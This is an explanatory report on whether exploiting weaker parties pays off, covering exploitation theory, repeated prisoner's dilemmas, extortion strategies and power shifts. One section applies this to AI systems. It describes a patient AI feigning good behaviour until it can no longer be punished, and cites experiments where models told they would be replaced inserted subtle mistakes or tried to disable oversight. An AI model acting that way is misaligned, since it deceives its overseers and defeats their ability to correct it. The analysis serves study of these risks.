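# Does exploiting others undermine a powerful agent's long-run success?

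## What exploitation, power and long-run success mean

The claim that exploitation defeats itself means that a powerful agent that takes advantage of weaker ones ends up worse off, by its own aims, than if it had held back. The agent may be a person, a firm, a ruler, a parasite or an AI system. Versions of the claim appear in game theory, economic history, biology and, more recently, arguments about how an AI system far more capable than humans would treat them. These versions seldom make the same argument. Some depend on the victim retaliating, some on the victim leaving or wasting away, and some on third parties, so an agent strong enough to withstand one of these may still be vulnerable to another. "Exploit", "power" and "success" also have several meanings each, and the answer depends on which are used, so the terms need to be defined first.

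### Taking more than a fair share

Wertheimer and Zwolinski's *Exploitation* (2001), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines exploiting others as taking unfair advantage of them. The article's current version keeps this definition and adds that the advantage comes from the other party's vulnerability. Plenty of advantage-taking is harmless. A chess player, for example, does nothing wrong by attacking a hole in the opponent's defence.

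Philosophers distinguish harmful exploitation, such as slavery, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from exploitation that leaves both sides better off, as a badly paid job may. Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, and a worker with no other options needs $2 an hour to subsist and is paid $3. Together they create a surplus of $8 an hour, of which the employer keeps $7. The worker is $1 an hour better off than with no job but still has a complaint, because a fair deal would have paid more. In such cases, exploitation comes "at the victim's expense" compared with a fair deal, not compared with no deal.

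As a working definition, exploitation is taking a larger share from a dealing than fair cooperation would give, at the other party's expense and because of its weaker position.

The working definition of exploitation does not depend on the exploiter's state of mind. Some philosophers think it should. Benjamin Ferguson has argued that one party exploits another only if it believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other. That condition may be right for assigning blame, but it is unhelpful for asking whether exploitation benefits the exploiter. A parasite has no beliefs about wronging its host, and an AI system may have none either, yet both can take too much. Ordinary usage does include a moral judgment. In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, Ferguson reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use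 of power to secure unequal outcomes. The working definition is close to this, but without the word "unjust".

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) distinguish exploitation from coercion, deception and paternalism in the context of AI systems. On their account, coercion uses force or a threat to make someone worse off, and deception shapes what a person knows. Exploitation steers people towards someone else's material gain, whereas paternalism steers them towards what the person steering thinks is good for them. One act can fit several of these categories. Criminals who use ransomware, for example, both coerce and exploit the owner of the locked files. But a social media company can profit from its users' attention while harming their health, without threatening or lying to them. In these examples, people or firms use software to exploit others. The question of whether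 exploitation undermines the exploiter's own aims also arises when an AI system is itself the agent.

The word "exploit" and its derivatives also have two technical uses that are unrelated to this report's question. In the study of learning, to "exploit" (as in "explore or exploit") means to use the option that has given the best results so far instead of trying another. In game solving, the "exploitability" of a strategy is the amount an ideal opponent could gain against it.

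### A water seller, a thief and a farmer

Suppose a trader comes upon a hiker lost in the desert and asks $1,000 for the only bottle of water. Nearly everyone would call this exploitation, so the definition should cover it. It would not if a fair share meant an equal split of the surplus, which seems the natural reading. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the trader, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million. The hiker gets 99.9 per cent of that surplus, so an equal-split test would imply that the hiker is exploiting the trader.

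The fair share has to be set some other way. Wertheimer proposed using the price a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that if anchors generally sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. By this standard, the trader's excess is nearly the whole $1,000. One objection is that someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich because they are hungry, yet the seller has done nothing unfair. Other theorists, including Hillel Steiner, trace exploitation to a past injustice that weakened one party's position, but a hiker who merely planned badly has suffered no such injustice.

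Most of this dispute can stay unresolved. Finding out whether the trader would have earned more in the long run by asking $20 doesn't require knowing whether the fair price is $5 or $50.

A thief makes no offer and leaves the victim worse off than if the two had never met. The thief would have gained nothing from fair cooperation, and succeeds because the victim is weaker or asleep. Theft fits the definition as long as "dealing" includes encounters that one side never agreed to. Like the trader, the thief depends on other people continuing to have something to take, and both would be ruined if nobody used the road.

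When a farmer clears a forest to plant wheat, the animals in it die. The farmer wants the land they live on and has no use for them or anything they produce. This is elimination, which means removing the other party and using its resources directly, so that nothing is left to exploit. A test from the economist John Roemer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, helps to distinguish elimination from exploitation. A group is exploited if it would do better by withdrawing from the society, if the rest would then do worse, and if the rest dominate it. Feudal lords, for example, would have been worse off without their serfs. The test needs one change to fit the forest, because animals that withdrew and took the forest with them would leave the farmer without a field. If the animals vanished but the land stayed, the farmer would lose nothing and save some work.

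People have also treated other people this way. Monthly Review's *Marx and the Indigenous* discusses a passage in which Karl Marx noticed that England's North American colonies paid the same bounty for a scalp as for a prisoner, £50 in the case of women and children. Buyers who wanted slaves would have paid more for living captives, and Marx concluded that the colonists' aim was to exterminate.

Several arguments that apply to the trader and the thief do not apply to the farmer. A thief who takes everything from a town this year will find less to steal there next year, but the farmer wants the deer gone. Dead deer cannot retaliate or leave for better treatment elsewhere. Victims may still resist while they are being eliminated, and outsiders may object. But arguments that assume the strong party needs the weak one to stay alive do not apply here, and they would not apply to an AI system that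 had more use for humans' land and energy than for humans themselves.

### Power and self-defeat

Power is the ability to impose outcomes on others and to bear or prevent their retaliation. An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. The trader can impose a price because the hiker will otherwise die of thirst, but a stronger hiker might take the bottle. Power also depends on the partner and the setting. The same trader has none over customers in a town with three wells. Nor does power require force. London and Heidari hold that controlling what the other party knows, or the circumstances in which it chooses, is sufficient for domination. Restraint is taking less than one's power currently allows.

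A policy is self-defeating if it yields the agent less, by its own aims, than some milder policy open to it. Self-defeating exploitation may therefore still be profitable. The employer in the earlier example pays $3 for an hour of work worth $10 and keeps $7. At a wage of $6, the employer would keep $4. If the worker quits after 1,000 hours at the low wage but would have stayed for 2,000 at the higher one, the low wage earns the employer $7,000 and the higher one would have earned $8,000. If the worker would have stayed for 2,000 hours at either wage, the low wage earns $14,000 against $8,000, so it isn't self-defeating. The low wage earns less only if it shortens the worker's stay to less than four-sevenths of what it would have been at the higher wage.

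Whether exploitation is wrong is a separate question from whether it undermines the exploiter's success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an exploiter who ends up poorer because of unforeseen costs has still exploited somebody. Getting rich doesn't excuse exploitation either. Philosophers disagree about how wrong exploitation is when both sides benefit. For example, a seller with every right to stay at home might instead sell generators after a storm at a steep price that buyers willingly pay. Most theorists of exploitation think this can be worse than staying at home, but they need to explain why. Sales figures can't settle that disagreement, and proving that gouging is wrong would not show that it loses money. The two questions are connected, though, because an agent with no moral motives might still hold back if exploitation left it worse off. That is as good a reason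 to check the claim that exploitation undermines success with some suspicion as it is to hope the claim is true.

### Which score counts

Suppose two agents, one hard and one mild, each deal with the same three partners over a year. The scores below are invented, with the agent's score first and the partner's second.

| Agent | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Agent's total | Partners beaten |
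|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 14 to 9 | 12 to 7 | 11 to 10 | 37 | 3 of 3 |
| Mild | 30 to 30 | 27 to 29 | 24 to 26 | 81 | 0 of 3 |

The hard agent finishes ahead of each partner, but it ends the year with less than half of the mild agent's total because its partners gave it little. Exploitation therefore succeeds if the aim is to finish ahead of each partner, as it might be for two states on the edge of war, but fails badly if the aim is to have as much as possible.

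In this report, long-run success means total gain over time unless otherwise stated. Other measures include a lead over one partner, survival, and share of a population, and an agent can do well by one measure and badly by another. Where agents with high scores multiply and agents with low scores die out, an exploitative agent could outscore every partner it meets and still become a smaller share of the population. This matters a great deal for extortion strategies, which secure their user a fixed multiple of the partner's surplus in repeated play.

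### The prisoner's dilemma and the weight of the future

Most of the formal work on these questions uses one small game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried it out in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row; the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing, and yet both would be better off if both kept quiet. In the general version, keeping quiet becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". With the standard payoffs (first number to the row player) the game looks like this:

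| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players who cooperate earn 3 each (conventionally labelled R, for reward), and two who defect earn 1 each (P, for punishment). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (T, for temptation) and the cooperator earns 0 (S, for the sucker's payoff). Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up with less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Taking turns at exploiting each other would average only 2.5 a round for each player, so steady cooperation is the best the pair can do together.

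The table gives both players the same payoffs, which ignores differences in power. For the dilemma to exist, each player must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the stronger player gets 4 from mutual defection instead of 1, because the weaker player can barely hurt it. The stronger player then prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so it faces no dilemma, whatever the weaker player's payoffs are. An argument for restraint based on the symmetric table therefore leaves out much of what makes an agent powerful.

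A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repetition can change that, because each player can respond in later rounds to what the other did. In theory, cooperation fails again if the players know which round is last. Both will defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Real people rarely play like this, and usually cooperate until near the end. Still, the reasoning is relevant to any agent that can foresee a point when it will no longer need its partners, since that point is effectively a known last round.

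When nobody knows which round will be the last, theorists use a discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period's gain relative to this period's. It can represent impatience or the probability that the dealings will continue, and the mathematics is nearly the same. A gain two periods away has weight δ², a gain three periods away has weight δ³, and so on. Losing one unit in every future period is therefore equivalent to losing δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) units now. This is 9 units at δ = 0.9, 1 unit at δ = 0.5, and about 0.11 units at δ = 0.1. So a patient agent, one with a high δ, has far more to lose from a damaged relationship than an impatient one with the same partners and payoffs.

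Patience does not settle how to play, however, because no rule is best against every partner. Against partners who ignore the past, constant defection earns the most. Against partners who cooperate until the first defection and then never again, a patient player does better to cooperate throughout. So whether exploitation defeats itself depends heavily on what the exploited, and anyone watching, are able to do about it. Six arguments give reasons for a powerful agent to hold back for its own sake:

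- Retaliation: the exploited party hits back, at a cost to the exploiter greater than the extra share.
- Exit: the exploited party leaves or warns others, and the exploiter runs short of partners.
- Depletion: taking too much now shrinks the source of later gains.
- Coalitions: weak parties join forces against a strong one that none could resist alone.
- Adaptation: the exploited party changes the habit that made it easy to exploit.
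- Answering to someone stronger: the agent may one day face a greater power that treats it as it treated the weak.

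## Retaliation by the exploited

A strong party may hold back from exploiting others because they could retaliate. Retaliation makes exploitation self-defeating only under four conditions. The two parties must meet again; a thief who never returns to a town can ignore the people he robbed there. The victim must be able to harm the exploiter, and must actually do so. Finally, the exploiter must care enough about the future for that harm to outweigh the extra share it takes today.

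### How patient the exploiter must be

Suppose the victim cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a rule that theorists call a grim trigger. A partner who always cooperates earns R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A partner who defects earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

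With the standard payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. An agent that gives the next round at least half the weight of this one does better to hold back. Vincent Conitzer's lecture on cooperation between AI systems, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which also give 0.5. He adds a more general result, the folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in repeated games. The theorem requires each player to earn more from cooperating than it could if the others punished it, a condition that matters a great deal for powerful agents.

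Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available in this game, so any milder one deters only more patient exploiters. If the victim retaliates for a single round and then forgives, the exploiter gains 2 now and loses 2 a round later, which never deters an agent that discounts the future at all. Two rounds of retaliation are enough if δ is at least 0.62. Slow detection also weakens the threat. Conitzer points out that the usual models assume everyone sees a defection at once, and he and Catherine Moon have studied networks in which the news spreads slowly. If a victim who retaliates permanently needs five rounds to notice, the exploiter collects 5 in each of them, and the minimum δ for deterrence rises from 0.5 to about 0.87.

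### When the victim can barely hit back

If the victim is weaker, its retaliation lowers the strong party's payoff only to P′, which is higher than the usual 1. The other payoffs stay the same, so the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − P′).

| Strong party's payoff under retaliation (P′) | Loss per round compared with cooperation | Lowest δ at which it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
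| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | none | none is high enough |

In every row, the strong party gains 2 by defecting, but the amount it loses afterwards varies. If δ is the chance that the dealings continue for another round, the first row requires the relationship to have an expected length of 2 rounds, the third 5 and the fourth 21.

An agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 earns a total of 30 by cooperating. If it defects and the victim can hold it to 1 per round afterwards, it earns only 14. If the victim can only hold it to 2.5 per round, defecting earns 27.5, which is still worse than cooperating. At 2.9 per round, defecting earns 31.1, so the agent does better by exploiting the victim.

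The retaliation argument therefore weakens gradually as the strong party's power grows. While P′ is below 3, extra patience can make up for the victim's weakness. At 3 it no longer can, because exploitation brings no later loss for a patient agent to consider. Above 3, the strong party no longer faces a dilemma, and a more patient agent has more to gain by exploiting.

But a party that is weak in one dealing may be strong in another. Conitzer describes work with Moon on two people who sit on two committees together. Repetition cannot sustain cooperation on either committee alone, or across both if the same person chairs both. It can if each person chairs one, because each then has somewhere to retaliate. Similarly, a worker whose employer depends on their silence about the accounts can retaliate by speaking up. The relevant P′ is the one left after the victim has used every means it has,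 so an agent is exempt from this argument only if it is the stronger party in nearly all its dealings.

Repetition does not help if the first attack can eliminate the victim. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. However long they might otherwise live side by side, neither can rely on retaliating after a betrayal, because the one betrayed will be dead. This is the elimination problem again, and a high δ does not solve it.

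### Whether the victim will carry out the threat

A victim who is able to retaliate may still decide against it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a victim does better by retaliating while the exploiter keeps defecting, since defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. But if the exploiter offers to make peace, a victim who retaliates permanently gives up the 3 a round that mutual cooperation would yield, and an exploiter who expects the victim to relent has little to fear. Outside the game, retaliation usually harms the victim from the start. Strikers lose their wages, and rebels may lose their lives.

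Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the question as a two-move game, which he applies to humans facing a very powerful AI system. The strong party either trades or steals, and the weak party then either punishes a theft or lets it go. The weak party punishes only if doing so leaves it better off. Knowing this, the strong party trades if the threat of punishment is credible and otherwise steals.

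If a victim loses 10 by punishing a theft, then in a single encounter it will punish a theft of 12 but not a theft of 9, so a calculating exploiter takes 9. This kind of retaliation limits exploitation but does not prevent it. When thefts are repeated, losing 9 every round with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 amounts to losing 90, so losing 10 in a fight is well worth it if the fight stops the thefts. If the fight would not stop any of them, the threat of retaliation is again empty. The victim needs patience as well as strength, because the losses from fighting come now and the better terms come later.

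Some victims fight even when they expect to lose. Fearon observes that a small state or group may choose a losing war against a much larger one to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate, so that later exploiters leave it alone. He mentions Finland and the Chechens as possible examples. People can also punish exploiters without calculating such a benefit. In experiments, they often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate partner even though refusing costs them money.

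The exploiter also has to believe the threat. Anyone can claim to be ready to fight, so Fearon argues that a warning is informative only if it involves a sacrifice that a less determined party would be unwilling to make. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the state secretary had already written that he expected some "blustering" from St Petersburg.

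Japan had a different difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if his forces struck immediately. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of the army, and revealing the war plan would have made the army less dangerous. Japan attacked and won. A threat that nobody believes doesn't restrain the powerful party, but it can still make exploitation a mistake, which that party discovers only afterwards.

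### When power is about to shift

Now suppose the balance of power shifts over time. The victim can cut the strong party's payoff to 1 today, but from some later round the strong party will earn 4 even under full retaliation, which makes it immune. If both sides know when that round will come, it works like a known last round, and cooperation can fail long before then.

If nobody knows when the agent will become immune to retaliation, it may have good reason to cooperate until then. Suppose that in each round the agent has a probability h of becoming immune from the next round on, and that its earlier conduct doesn't affect what it earns once immune. The threat of retaliation then covers only the rounds in which the agent is still vulnerable, so cooperation requires δ(1 − h) to be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and h is 10 per cent, δ(1 − h) is 0.81, and the agent cooperates until it becomes immune.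 If h is 50 per cent, it falls to 0.45, and the agent defects at once. Faster growth in power therefore makes even temporary cooperation harder to sustain.

The side that expects to be weaker may not wait for that day, particularly if it is still the stronger side now. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to fighting but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) has a version in which war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. A few invented numbers show how it works.

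Two states divide an income of 1 a year, and both have a δ of 0.9, so the income is worth 10 in total. If they fight, the winner takes all the income from then on, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of it. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year onwards. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If it waits, it can get at most all of this year's income and 0.36 a year afterwards, because by then the rising state could expect the equivalent of 0.64 a year from a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.24, so the declining state attacks.

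A binding promise would spare both states a war. If the rising state could commit to taking only 0.4 a year forever, the declining state would get 6 and the rising state would get 4, far more than the 2.4 the rising state can expect from fighting now. But both states can foresee that a year later, the rising state could expect 6.4 from a war and only 4 from keeping its promise.

Neither side in this example misreads the other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects an invasion. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the surplus that peace preserves. That surplus is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could each secure by force. If the rising state's chance of winning had increased only to 60 per cent, waiting would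 have been worth 5.68 to the declining state, and it would have kept the peace.

Some historical cases resemble this, but few fit it exactly. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that Stalin would stop there, and a costly war followed. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon thinks it is hard to argue that this fear alone caused the war. The theory also implies that a rising state should avoid war while it grows, but Monteiro and Debs point out in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. So although the standard models predict that a rising power will cooperate until it is immune to retaliation, that cooperation is not guaranteed.

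The rising party's one other option is to give away some of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In Fearon's reading, this reduced their reason to attack it.

### What a growing AI system's good record can show

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the theory to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects the balance to shift towards the AI systems because capabilities improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may increasingly improve their successors. Under Powell's condition, the abrupt gains are the most worrying. Goldstein leaves vastly stronger systems out of the model because the stronger side loses less from a conflict as the gap widens, and eventually has little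 reason to bargain. In the terms used above, this is the case where P′ has passed 3.

Suppose an AI system has behaved well for five years, during which its operators could have retrained it or shut it down. A system that cared about people would have behaved well, but so would a patient system that cared only about its own goals and expected misconduct to be caught and punished. The record is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two it is, and another five years under the same conditions would add little. It does count against a system that is too impatient to wait or too careless to hide what it is doing, and it isn't evidence of anything bad. But it is mostly evidence of how the system behaves under threat of punishment, and the operators want to know how it will behave once they can no longer punish it.

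Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because the system had reason to hide it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites two experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, told that systems with different goals would replace them, did things such as slipping subtle mistakes into their answers or trying to disable oversight. Good behaviour would be better evidence of good intentions if the system believed that nobody would find out, or that nobody could respond. Such cases are hard to stage for a system that can recognise a test.

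People who expect to lose the ability to punish a system may restrict it while they still can, even if it has done nothing wrong. A system that foresees this has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law, humans and capable AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma of this sort. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, people also could not credibly promise to honour protections for AI wellbeing, especially as capabilities improve. Competing states face a similar problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that one state might attack before a rival finishes building a superintelligence.

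Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would keep each shift in power small enough to bargain over. Bargaining would still be difficult, because an agreement about self-improvement or an off-switch also affects which side will be stronger later.

But AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that states can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, as one way to make its commitments verifiable. Conitzer describes an older idea from Moshe Tennenholtz, in which two programs read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Cooperation is then an equilibrium even in a single round, where neither program can punish defection later. If a system's power is growing, others would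 also have to verify that it will still run the same code once it is immune to retaliation.

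## Extortion strategies and how they fare in a population

Victims can restrain an exploiter by punishing it, but the exploiter can punish them too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can cooperate just often enough to make the partner's cooperation worthwhile, stop whenever the partner defects, and keep most of the joint gain. Theorists long assumed that no simple strategy could do this. The best-known evidence on repeated play came from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

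In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), Press and Dyson showed that the assumption was wrong. William Press, a computer scientist, had written a program to search for stable strategies, and it kept crashing. The crashes all occurred at points on a plane where a player's strategy doesn't affect its own score, but the program assumed that it always does. Press took the puzzle to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later. Press tells the story in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge.

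### Fixing the ratio between two scores

The strategies they found look back only one round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. An extortion strategy chooses these so that

(own score − P) = χ × (other's score − P)

where the scores are long-run averages per round and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. The amount by which a score exceeds P is the player's surplus, so with χ = 3 the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's. With the standard payoffs, one rule that achieves this uses the probabilities 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0.

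| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works because a player who stops cooperating must start again before it can stop a second time, so in a long game it switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. After both players cooperate, the extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/13. After cooperating alone, it always stops. After defecting alone, it starts again with probability 7/13, and after both defect, it never does.

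Let a be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, b the share in which only the extortioner does, and c the share in which only the partner does. Because stops and starts balance, 4a + 13b = 7c. The fourth column of the table shows that the extortioner's average surplus minus three times the partner's is −4a − 13b + 7c, which is therefore zero. This holds however the partner plays.

This short proof follows one in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). Press and Dyson's own proof uses a determinant, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. The player can force this determinant to equal zero, which is why the whole family is called "zero-determinant strategies". Besides extorting, a player can use these strategies to fix the partner's score at any level between 1 and 3, although it cannot fix its own. Tit for tat also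 belongs to the family, as the case χ = 1, in which the two scores are equal.

A longer memory does not help the partner escape extortion. Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers only the previous round, a partner with a longer memory gets the same results as it would with some one-round rule.

The results above give every round the same weight. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) worked out what a player can enforce when later rounds count for less. A strategy that looks back only one round can still enforce anything that a more complex strategy could, but the discount factor δ must be high enough. For χ = 3 and the standard payoffs, the minimum δ is 9/13, or about 0.69. An extortioner therefore has to be somewhat patient, as a cooperator does.

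### Why the partner gives in

If the partner always cooperates and the extortioner cooperates in a share x of rounds, then x must equal (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The extortioner earns 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 41/11, or 3.73. The partner earns 3 when the extortioner cooperates and nothing when it defects, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

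A partner who always cooperates earns 1.91, and defecting lowers that score. A partner who cooperates at random in 90 per cent of rounds earns 1.84, one who cooperates in half of them earns 1.52, and one who never cooperates earns 1. The extortioner's score also falls, from 3.73 to 3.53, 2.56 and 1.

The partner always receives a quarter of the pair's total surplus, so it does best by making that total as large as possible. In each round, the total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If the partner defects, it reduces the total at once and guarantees that the extortioner will defect in the next round. Full cooperation is therefore best for the partner, even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

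There is a limit to how much an extortioner can demand. At χ = 10 it earns 4.13 from a fully cooperative partner, who earns 1.31. As χ rises further, their scores approach 4.33 and 1, and the partner's reason to cooperate disappears.

Against a partner who responds in this way, the extortioner earns 0.73 more per round than it would from steady mutual cooperation, so extortion isn't self-defeating. Constant defection would earn it 5 per round while the partner kept cooperating, but a partner who cares about its own score would soon stop cooperating.

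Press and Dyson call a partner "evolutionary" if it adjusts its play to raise its own score without considering what the other player is trying to do. They simulated such a partner against an extortioner with χ = 5. The partner changed its probabilities in small steps, each of which raised its score. In every run, the extortioner ended up with the maximum score, 3.94, while the partner earned 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but they suggest that an extortioner facing such a partner can set its strategy once and does not need to change it.

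A partner who realises that the extortioner might change its terms can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. Refusing lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, and it achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People in experiments often refuse. Partners who are able to end the relationship can also do that.

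### What happens when extortion spreads

When two players both use the rule with χ = 3, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both earn 1. The players eventually defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again.

How extortioners do against one another may never matter in a contest between two fixed players. But it matters a great deal where successful behaviour is copied by learning or inheritance, as the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the Edge discussion. Extortioners then meet one another more often as they become more successful.

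In a population of players who always cooperate, each earns 3. A single extortioner among them earns 3.73, so others copy it. But extortioners earn only 1 against each other, so the strategy stops spreading when they make up four-ninths of the population. Both types then earn about 2.52, less than everyone earned before the first extortioner arrived.

Even this mixture doesn't last. A player who always defects would earn 3.22 on average, because defectors earn 5 against each cooperator while extortioners earn only 3.73. Defectors therefore multiply, the cooperators eventually die out, and the extortioners have nobody left to exploit. Everyone then earns 1. A few tit-for-tat players could now invade, since they earn 1 against everyone else but 3 against each other.

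Hilbe and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of finite populations, in which players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try a new strategy. They used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger one. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. They do exactly as well as constant defectors when the two meet, so they can replace defectors by chance. Once defectors were rare, a cooperative rule called win-stay, lose-shift took over. It cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

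The result holds beyond the donation game. Hilbe and colleagues report that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, using the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, also found that zero-determinant strategies do not prevail in large populations.

Some strategies in the same mathematical family do prosper. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which bear the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation, whereas an extortioner takes the larger share of gains. With the standard payoffs, full cooperation earns each player 3. A generous player might earn 2 while its partner earns 2.5, so it loses 1 and its partner loses 0.5.

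Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no new strategy can take over the population more often than it would by chance. When payoff differences only weakly affect who is copied, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust in a population of N players if the partner's loss is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the strategy's own loss. This threshold is 0.58 for 10 players and falls towards one-half as the population grows. Generosity has a limit too, because a player who hardly punishes defection encourages more of it. By contrast, in any population of more than two players, some generous strategy can displace an extortionate one.

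Simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortion evolved, on average, to generosity. When players could use any rule based only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

### Winning matches and losing tournaments

In the largest of these contests, extortioners beat nearly every opponent but finished close to the bottom overall. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament among 204 strategies and repeated each 2,000-round match 60 times.

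| Strategy | Rank by score | Score per round | Matches won | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy, produced by simulated evolution | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| A generous zero-determinant strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% | 69% |
| Constant defection | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioner won 86 per cent of its matches but earned less than two-thirds as much as the best strategy. Most of its rounds ended in mutual defection, because few of the other entrants adjusted their play the way Press and Dyson's evolutionary partner does. The extortioner got its fixed ratio of surpluses, but the surpluses were usually very small.

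Exploitation sometimes succeeded when it was selective. The top strategies cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones. Nobody designed them to do this. The behaviour emerged from a process that selected for total score, because telling opponents apart helped. Knight and colleagues conclude that "unconditional extortion is self defeating", which does not rule out extorting only weak opponents. The population argument is much weaker against an agent that can recognise which partners will give in.

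Tournament rankings also depend on which strategies enter. The extortioner would have done much better in a field full of naive learners. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of setting.

### Small populations, stubborn players and slow adapters

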